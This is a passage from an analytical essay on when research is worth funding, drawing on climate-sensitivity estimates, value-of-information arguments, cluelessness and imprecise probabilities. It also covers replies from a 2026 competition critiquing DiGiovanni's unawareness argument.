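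However, this happens because Freeman and colleagues raised the middle value from 3 to 3.32°C to keep the average the same. The IPCC didn't announce that increase. If the middle value stays at 3°C, the average falls to 2.94°C and expected damage falls by about 7%. Freeman and colleagues show that willingness to pay can rise even when the average falls, but only if the extra spread outweighs the lower average, which it doesn't in this version. Whether the 2013 range was bad news therefore depends on what one thinks happened to the middle of the distribution, for which the IPCC gave no best estimate.

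Their argument also doesn't show that the research was a waste. Scientists who reason as ideal Bayesians can't expect a study to raise the variance of their beliefs on average, because if they expected new evidence to widen their range, they should already have a wider one. But a particular result can still widen it. If the earlier range was too confident, a government that relied on it was buying too little protection, and the wider range would be a reason to buy more.

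### How the range narrowed

Roe and Baker were right in their prediction about the next IPCC report, as the range in 2013 was no narrower than in 2007. But in the following report, in 2021, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the range Charney's committee had given. It put at least a 90% chance on a sensitivity between 2 and 5°C, though it had only medium confidence in the upper figure.

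Much of the groundwork came from a large 2020 assessment by Steven Sherwood and colleagues. They combined three kinds of evidence: studies of individual feedbacks, including clouds; the warming since the nineteenth century; and past climates colder and warmer than today's. Their main calculation gave a two-thirds chance of a sensitivity between 2.6 and 3.9°C. They found that values below 2°C were hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence, and that the amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C.

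Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. RealClimate (2020) explained that estimates from past climates depend on uncertain reconstructions of temperatures, greenhouse gases and ice sheets, and that a colder world may not respond in the same way as a warmer one. But an error in reconstructing an ice sheet has no obvious connection to an error in measuring pollution. When the errors are independent, several weak results can together provide strong evidence, as the fund's two weak studies did.

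Suppose the analyst who started with a 45% chance of a sensitivity above 6°C considers three independent kinds of evidence, each three times as probable if the sensitivity is below 6°C as if it is above. Together they favour the lower values by 27 to 1, which reduces the 45% to 3%. An analyst who started at 9% would end at 0.4%. The statistical choice still makes a difference, but far less than it did when the recent record was the only evidence.

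Climate models alone would not have produced the narrower range, because the models available for the 2021 report had sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C, a wider spread than the previous generation's. Part of the improvement came from choosing a more convenient target. Sherwood and colleagues estimated the sensitivity implied by the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. According to RealClimate, this leaves out some very slow feedbacks and is slightly smaller than the equilibrium sensitivity in most models.

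The IPCC has not issued a new assessment of the physical science since 2021, so in 2026 its likely range for climate sensitivity is still 2.5 to 4°C. Some scientists reject that range. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the sensitivity is about 4.5°C.

Progress looks more modest when measured with Roe and Baker's formula. The old range of 1.5 to 4.5°C corresponds to an *f* between 0.20 and 0.73, and the new one to an *f* between 0.52 and 0.70. The lower bound of *f* rose by 0.32, while the upper bound fell by only 0.03. Scientists learned a great deal about how weak the feedbacks could be and much less about how strong they could be, roughly as the 2007 papers suggested they would. RealClimate wrote in 2007 that low values were nearly ruled out and that high ones would be much harder to exclude.

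A funder who fully accepted "Call Off the Quest" would have underestimated what research could achieve. Allen and Frame had a good case that evidence from the recent climate alone couldn't establish an upper limit, but this didn't rule out establishing one by combining several sources. In 2006, Annan and Hargreaves had already published the method that later worked, which combined the recent record with evidence from the last ice age. A funder who hears that a question is unanswerable should ask which kinds of evidence the claim covers, and whether anyone has tried to combine them.

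The failure to narrow the range for thirty years was also weaker evidence than it seemed that narrowing it was impractical. The methods of those years hadn't worked, but scientists had learned more about clouds and past climates than the published range reflected. A funder who judged the field only by the width of the range would have seen no progress until shortly before the question became much more tractable.

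### What governments did with the answer

The first premise is harder to defend in this case than the second. In 2021 the IPCC also narrowed its likely range for the transient response, from 1.0–2.5°C to 1.4–2.2°C. That is close to the halving Hope had valued at about $10 trillion, and it came within a year of his earlier date.

It is difficult to point to a government that changed its emissions as a result. Governments had already agreed in the 2015 Paris Agreement to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, and they kept those goals after 2021. When they adopted the agreement, they also acknowledged that the cuts they had promised fell far short of what those goals required. A government that is already cutting too slowly for a sensitivity of 2.5°C has no reason to change its policy when scientists rule out a sensitivity of 1.5°C.

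Most of the value that Hope calculated therefore probably hasn't materialized. The research is still worth something, since governments can use the narrower range in setting later targets, and the finding that high emissions are unlikely to be harmless may have helped to keep the Paris goals in place. That influence is hard to detect, because nobody can observe what governments would have done with the wider range.

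Better forecasts can also help people who don't control the world's emissions. *Better Predictions, Better Allocations* (Freeman, Groom and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that if international agreements fail, scientific advances can still improve adaptation, for example by helping people save for future losses or move production elsewhere. A town deciding whether to move houses away from a river might use a better forecast even if no government changed its carbon price. But the town would need to know what will happen to its own river, and a narrower range for the average global temperature provides only part of that information.

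## When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

The fund's calculations started from a probability of 0.3 for model 1, in which worms do harm in proportion to their number. Nobody measured that figure, and after another hour of discussion the trustees might have settled on 0.2 or 0.5. At 0.5 they would have bought tablets. The fifth premise of the argument for research is that the fund can trust such probabilities well enough to judge what a study is worth.

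### Preferring the less tested option

Many donors respond to shaky figures by favouring programmes with more evidence behind them. In 2016 GiveWell worried that explicit expected-value calculations don't seem to penalise poorly grounded estimates. For example, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit might guess wildly that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. The calculation would then favour the research.

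The philosopher Amanda Askell drew the opposite lesson in *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (2019). She argues that when two programmes have the same expected value, donors should prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because investing in it can show donors how well it works, which may improve their later decisions.

The argument relies on resilience, which is how little someone should expect a probability to change with more evidence or thought. *The Moral Value of Information* (Askell, 2017) compares an untested coin with one that has landed heads about half the time in a million flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is 1/2 for both. But if every bias seemed equally likely at the start for the untested coin, five heads in a row would raise its probability to 6/7, while hardly changing the probability for the tested one.

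In the talk's main example, a doctor can't tell which of two diseases a patient has. Two well-tested drugs each add ten years of life in one disease and nothing in the other, so either adds five years on average. A new drug, tested in only one trial, works equally well in both diseases, and the doctor thinks it equally likely to add two years or ten. That is six years on average, so the doctor prescribes it. A further trial costing $5,000 would show which figure is right. If it's two, the doctor will go back to the older drugs, which add five, so patients can expect an average of 7.5 extra years after a trial instead of six. A trial of the older drugs would be worth almost nothing.

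Each treatment costs $100, so the $5,000 could instead treat 50 patients and add 300 years of life. The trial does more good if its result guides the treatment of over 200 later patients. (Askell says 2,000, but the other numbers in the talk give 200.)

The fund would be in a similar position if it gave model 1 a probability of 0.4 and so expected 10 units from either tablets or cash. If it started with tablets and followed the children, it might learn which model is right. Each later grant would then be worth 22 units on average.

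But this advantage disappears if the result of trying the option comes too late to inform later decisions. Suppose a gambler may make the $12 bet from the chewing-gum example twice, on either the untested coin or the well-tested one. The first bet on the untested coin also serves as a test flip, which is worth $2, so that coin is worth $2 more than the other. If the gambler must decide on both bets before either coin is flipped, the untested coin is worth no more than the well-tested one, although the gambler knows just as little about it as before.

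So a probability can rest on very little evidence and still be unlikely to change soon. Askell's conditions for exploring allow for this, since they include information that is easy to get and little harm from delay. If the children's adult earnings are the only sign of whether the tablets worked, the fund can't get that evidence in time, just as nobody can flip the coin in time.

### Consequences in the far future

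Judgements about the distant effects of ordinary acts are the least tested. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being clueless about these effects. Gregory Lewis explains both in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, using the example of a donation to charity.

Clicking "donate" now rather than a moment later might change the timing of other people's actions, and so which children they conceive and who their descendants are. The consequences could be vast, but we have no more reason to expect them to be better after the earlier click than after the later one. This is called simple cluelessness, and most people are content to ignore it.

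In complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves children's lives by providing bednets. This may increase the future population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children once they expect them to survive. A larger population might speed up science or threaten social stability. These effects could easily outweigh the lives saved, and nobody has grounds for assuming they cancel out.

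Lewis thinks the difference is mainly resilience. Nobody will find out which click leads to fewer hurricanes, so more thought about it is wasted. But he would expect an hour, a week or a decade of thinking about whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future to change his best guess, even if he remained almost as uncertain. He thinks such questions are extremely hard but not hopeless. He calls it "a grave mistake" to offer naive guesses about them while working hard on easier, less consequential questions.

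An example with invented numbers supports him. Suppose one charity is ahead of another by 1 unit of near-term good, with a standard error of half a unit. The long-term difference between them has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 units. A study that removed the near-term error would be worth about 0.004 units, because it would rarely change the choice. A year's thought about the long term that would typically move the estimate by 5 units would be worth about 1.5 units, over 300 times as much, although it would reduce the long-term standard deviation only from 100 to 99.9. The near-term study is better only if the year's thought would typically move the estimate by less than half a unit.

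This calculation assumes that the donor's estimate changes because they have learned something. A donor who changes their mind about economic growth after every book has a very fragile estimate, but may be no closer to the truth after ten books than after one.

Lewis's evidence that guesses about such questions have some value comes from forecasting tournaments. In December 2017, one question was whether another EU member would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of most of the countries and gave a probability of 10%. No country scheduled one, and he scored 0.02 on a scale where lower is better and an answer of 50% would have scored 0.5. His average over all his questions was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster.

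But these forecasters can learn from their mistakes because their questions are settled within a year or so. Nobody has scored a forecast of what population growth does over ten thousand years. Lewis admits this, but argues that the reasoning is similar enough for the forecasters' success to extend to such long-range forecasts.

### If the effects can be learned

A commenter on Lewis's essay presented donors with a dilemma. If long reflection shows that bednets are valuable mainly because they speed up economic growth, donors should look for whatever speeds up growth the most instead of giving to bednets, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if that were also bednets. If nobody can learn whether the distant effects are good or bad, those effects give no reason for or against the donation, and donors can ignore them.

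The first half of this objection is persuasive about what to study. A donor should investigate whether growth is good before working out how much growth bednets cause. But it isn't a reason to avoid research on the far future, because an answer that leads to a better option can be worth more than one that only ranks the existing options. Lewis also favoured broad questions because their answers apply to many decisions.

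The second half assumes that effects nobody can predict have an expected value of zero. Other commenters replied that in complex cluelessness there is no single expected value at all. One of them listed four acts whose expected values might lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Act | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| First | −100 | 100 |
| Second | 5 | 50 |
| Third | 1 | 1,000 |
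| Fourth | 100 | 105 |

The fourth act is better than the second on any estimate. The third may be better or worse than either. It can't be equal to both, because then the second and fourth would be equal. The commenter called such options incomparable. Adding a dollar to one of two equal options makes it the better one, but adding a dollar to the third act wouldn't settle how it compares with the fourth.

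The original critic answered that donors have to put their money somewhere, so "I don't know" isn't an option. Donors do have to choose, but that doesn't give them a reason to choose one option over the other. If the reply from incomparability is right, it also weakens the case for easier research. Even if a perfect trial showed how many lives bednets save, a donor who cares about all the consequences would still be unable to say whether to buy them.

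### Sets of probabilities

Philosophers often represent such beliefs with imprecise probabilities, which are sets of probability functions instead of a single function. Suppose the fund's trustees agree only that the probability of model 1 is between 0.3 and 0.6. The expected payoff of tablets is then between 5 and 20 units, while cash is worth 10.

Under the maximality rule, the fund should prefer one option to another only if every probability in the set favours it. The probabilities here disagree, so the fund has no preference. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines this rule with the importance of indirect effects, and argues that the two are in tension with many priorities effective altruists have proposed. Another rule, Γ-maximin, ranks each option by its lowest expected payoff. A fund that followed it would give cash, because the lowest expected payoff from cash is 10,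 compared with 5 for the alternative.

Research can help a fund whose imprecise probabilities leave it with no preference between tablets and cash. If a study with an accuracy of 0.8 supports model 1, the fund's range for the probability of model 1 rises to between 0.63 and 0.86, and tablets are the better choice throughout the range. If the study supports model 2, the range falls to between 0.10 and 0.27, and cash is the better choice throughout.

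Lewis objects that a wider set can make learning impossible. If the trustees include one view that gives model 1 a probability of only 0.05, a favourable study raises it to 0.17, below the 0.4 at which tablets become better. A single view can therefore block a decision that is better under all the others. In the extreme case, if someone allows every possible starting view about a coin, no number of flips narrows the range at all. Lewis thinks that people nearly always have some sense of which views are more plausible, and that they do better to weight the views accordingly and average them.

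Askell also thinks people may have precise estimates but be unwilling to state them because they expect the estimates to change. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, disagrees. In *Should you go with your best guess?* he finds the arguments for always having definite beliefs unconvincing, and holds that picking one exact number over many equally defensible ones is arbitrary.

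### Refusing free information

According to Good's theorem, free information never harms an ideal Bayesian, but the theorem assumes precise probabilities. Imprecise probabilities can undergo dilation, which means they become less precise whatever the new information turns out to be.

Suppose an assistant tosses a fair coin, hides it, and puts down a card marked "heads" or "tails". The card either always matches the coin or always shows the opposite, and a gambler has no idea which. Before seeing the card, the gambler gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. If the card is marked "heads", the coin shows heads if cards match and tails if they don't, so the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1. A card marked "tails" has the same effect. Someone who thought the two arrangements equally likely would still give heads a probability of 1/2 after seeing either card.

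Now suppose the gambler can take a bet that wins $12 if the coin shows heads and loses $10 if it shows tails. Without seeing the card, the gambler expects to gain $1 and should accept. Once the gambler sees the card, the bet's lowest expected payoff is a loss of $10, whichever card it is, so a gambler who follows Γ-maximin will refuse. A gambler who foresees this will pay up to $1 to avoid seeing the card.

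In 2008, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed the refusal of free information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) reports that Bradley and Steele showed in 2016 that Γ-maximin can rationally require someone to pay to avoid free evidence. By contrast, maximality would permit a gambler to refuse the bet after seeing the card, but would not require it.

Iskandar finds that, under Γ-maximin, information can't have a negative value if the decision-maker chooses a plan before seeing it and one of the available plans is to ignore it. Its value can be negative if every available plan has to respond to the information. Suppose a different bet wins 1 unit if the card matches the coin and loses 1 if it doesn't. Someone who has to bet after one card and abstain after the other has a lowest expected payoff of −0.5, while someone who may abstain after both cards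 has a lowest expected payoff of 0.

Iskandar concludes that research funders are normally safe, because they can choose not to act on inconclusive evidence. But the gambler with the $12 bet was also free to ignore the card and no longer wanted to. A fund might likewise abandon a good programme because a confusing trial made the worst case look worse. To benefit from Iskandar's result, its trustees would have to decide in advance which trial findings would change the grant, and keep to that decision.

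### A range for the value of a study

Iskandar also proposes calculating the ordinary value of information for every probability in the set and reporting the range. For the fund's study with an accuracy of 0.8, the value is 4.4 units when the probability of model 1 is 0.3, and 2.8 when it is 0.6. The value peaks at 7.2 when the probability is 0.4, so an analyst who checked only the two ends would miss the maximum. The trustees can decide to buy a study costing 2 units, or reject one costing 8, without settling on a probability. They need to agree more closely on the probability only if the cost is between 2.8 and 7.2.

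The paper applies the method to a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Iskandar combined three views of how well the drug works with two estimates of patients' starting risk and two of their risk of dying in hospital, which gave twelve sets of assumptions. A conventional analysis using one set put the value of perfect information at £329 per patient. Across all twelve sets and every mixture of them, the value ranged from £84 to £514. If research had to be worth at least £50 per patient to justify its cost, it would meet that threshold under every set of assumptions, but it would never meet a threshold of £800. At £250, research would be justified according to the conventional analysis, but both that conclusion and the choice between the drug and standard care depend on which assumptions are right.

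For someone who follows Γ-maximin, the value of information can be higher than every figure in this range. Suppose one option gains 1 unit in state A and loses 1 in state B, the other does the reverse, and nothing is known about which state is actual. For any single probability of state A, perfect information is worth between 0 and 1. Under Γ-maximin it is worth 2, because it raises the lowest expected payoff from −1 to a certain 1. If the decision-maker can toss a coin between the options, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0, the value falls to 1.

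### Effects nobody has thought of

These methods need a set of probabilities that somebody can write down. DiGiovanni argues that an impartial altruist, who counts the welfare of everyone affected anywhere and at any time, faces a deeper problem, which he calls unawareness. Many possible consequences of an act are ones that nobody has thought of, or that people can describe only vaguely.

Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, divide his argument into three premises:

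1. To be justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, an altruist needs to think that it has a higher expected value, in a broad sense that doesn't require exact numbers.
2. Altruists shouldn't represent the value of acts by precise numbers, or force themselves to make a best guess when their understanding of the consequences is too coarse.
3. Their understanding of the consequences across the whole cosmos is too coarse, whether they use formal models or informal arguments.

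If all three are true, no act is justifiably better than any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni doesn't accept that unknown effects cancel out. Discovering an important new consideration usually gives people some reason to revise their view of what else they may have missed, and the reasons for revising it upwards and downwards are unlikely to balance exactly.

An altruist could respond by saving money, researching the question, and leaving the decision to successors who know more. DiGiovanni accepts that this could help those successors find better things to do, but argues that its side effects are uncertain in the same way. Other people might copy the saver and miss an urgent opportunity to do a great deal of good. The research might also draw attention to an option that turns out to be worse than what the altruist would otherwise have done.

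Even unlikely side effects can matter. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a project reduces the chance that AI will take control of the future from humanity. It raises the chance of a future run by benevolent people by ten percentage points, and the chance of one run by malevolent people by one point. Suppose the benevolent future is 1 unit better than the one run by AI. The project then does harm in expectation if the malevolent future is more than 10 units worse than the one run by AI. DiGiovanni thinks nobody can estimate these values precisely enough to rule that out.

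He says people can still act on other values, such as integrity and care for people close to them, rather than do nothing. He also says the imprecision is much less severe for local aims. Under his argument, if the fund aims only to help the children in its region, it can still compare tablets with cash and put a value on a trial. The argument applies to trustees who would justify the same trial by its effects on the whole future.

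### Replies from the 2026 competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited essays criticising the argument, with up to $50,000 for an exceptional one. Aldred's *Results* (2026) reports 76 entries. The judges (Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton) awarded the smaller prizes but not the large one, and said the winning essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the replies fail, since one judge had written the argument and another had published a similar one.

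The essay that won first prize accepted imprecise probabilities but argued that they still rule some acts out. Suppose the set contains two probability functions. Plan X has an expected value of 10 on the first and 0 on the second, plan Y has 0 and 10, and plan Z has 4 on both. Maximality doesn't rank any of the three above another. But tossing a coin between X and Y is worth 5 on both functions, so it is better than Z. An altruist can therefore reject Z and choose X or Y, each of which is best on one function.

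A judge called the argument neat but doubted that being best on one function is a strong reason to choose a plan, because the same plan may be terrible on another. X would pass the test even if it were worth −1,000 on the second function. A study passes the test if, on at least one reasonable view, it would do more good than any alternative. Many studies would pass, and so would many of their alternatives.

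Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that one act can be better than another to a degree. One of its formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected value and divides it by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If one act has a range from −10 to 30 and another from −20 to 20, the midpoints differ by 10 and the half-widths add up to 40, so the first act is preferable to a degree of 0.25. Vinding suggests acting on such scores, and thinks they may favour research and building up flexible resources.

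Vinding criticises maximality for being sensitive to outliers, but this formula is too. Adding a single pessimistic view that extends the first act's range down to −50 lowers its midpoint to −10 and changes the score to −0.17, which favours the second act. One judge objected that nobody can say where the edges of such ranges are. A commenter on the essay doubted that the set contains any information beyond what all its members agree on.

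The other second-place essay defended a form of bracketing, in which people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In this version, they consider the effects on each individual and prefer an act that is better for someone and, as far as they can tell, not worse for anyone. The fund could then pay for a worm trial because it would help identifiable children, and leave the trial's distant effects out of the decision. One judge became more favourable to this version but doubted that it would give much guidance, since a donation to fight malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. DiGiovanni had also objected that the results of bracketing depend on how people group the effects. A donor who is sure that bednets save lives might be equally sure that they make some enormous happy future slightly less likely, and bracketing provides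 no rule for which of these effects to keep.

Michael Dickens returned to the evidence from forecasting in an entry in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). He argued that if good forecasts of past politics are evidence about next year's politics, which will also be new in many ways, then nothing prevents us from assigning probabilities to the far future, although the evidence for them is much weaker. DiGiovanni replied that he had never claimed the two cases differ in kind. In his view, the imprecision grows with the scale of the question and eventually becomes too large to allow a comparison. Neither of them can say where that happens, because nobody has records of forecasts over such long periods.

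Another entry proposed ignoring unawareness. It argued that if DiGiovanni is right, no act is better than another, so people lose nothing by assuming he is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that they may lose something, because if impartial reasons don't favor any act, people should decide by other moral reasons. An altruist who breaks a promise in order to act on a best guess about the far future, for example, has given up something definite.

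### Whether learning is a special case

It seems especially odd that a clueless altruist should have no reason even to try to become less clueless. The comment *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* makes this point about basic learning and about staying alive to use what one learns. If some future state of knowledge would justify a choice, taking steps to reach it should be better than acting at random. Learning also appears to work similarly in many fields, which raises the question of why it would stop working when the aim is impartial.

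The commenter accepts that knowledge has downsides, that dilation occurs, and that someone with imprecise probabilities may pay to avoid free information, but objects to treating every possible side effect as a serious obstacle. DiGiovanni had warned against thinking of our future selves as perfectly coherent extensions of our present ones. The commenter replies that they only need to be similar enough for learning to help on balance.

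For an ordinary aim, the benefits of learning usually exceed its side effects. If the fund studies worms, both the benefits and the likeliest mistakes concern the same group of children, and the trustees can compare them. For an impartial altruist, a study's side effects could be as large as anything it was meant to achieve, and learning's usual success with smaller aims is only modest evidence that the benefits would still be larger. To show that learning is special, we would need a reason to expect its benefits to exceed its side effects even at that scale. Good's theorem can't provide one, because it applies only to free information, and a study with side effects isn't free.

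*The Learning Trap*, an essay for the competition, addressed the dispute with a computer simulation comparing an agent with precise probabilities to agents with imprecise ones, including one that keeps to the status quo whenever its options are incomparable. One respondent granted that exploring first and then using the results would beat sticking to familiar options if the agent had enough time, but objected that nobody knows how much time an altruist has.

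Suppose exploring does 1 unit of harm a year for ten years and then allows a gain of 3 units a year. Exploring is worthwhile only if the total time available is more than about thirteen years. An altruist who thinks that time could be anything from twelve years to a million can't say whether to start. A fund that will close in fifteen years can tell that exploring is worthwhile, because it would lose 10 units and then gain 15.
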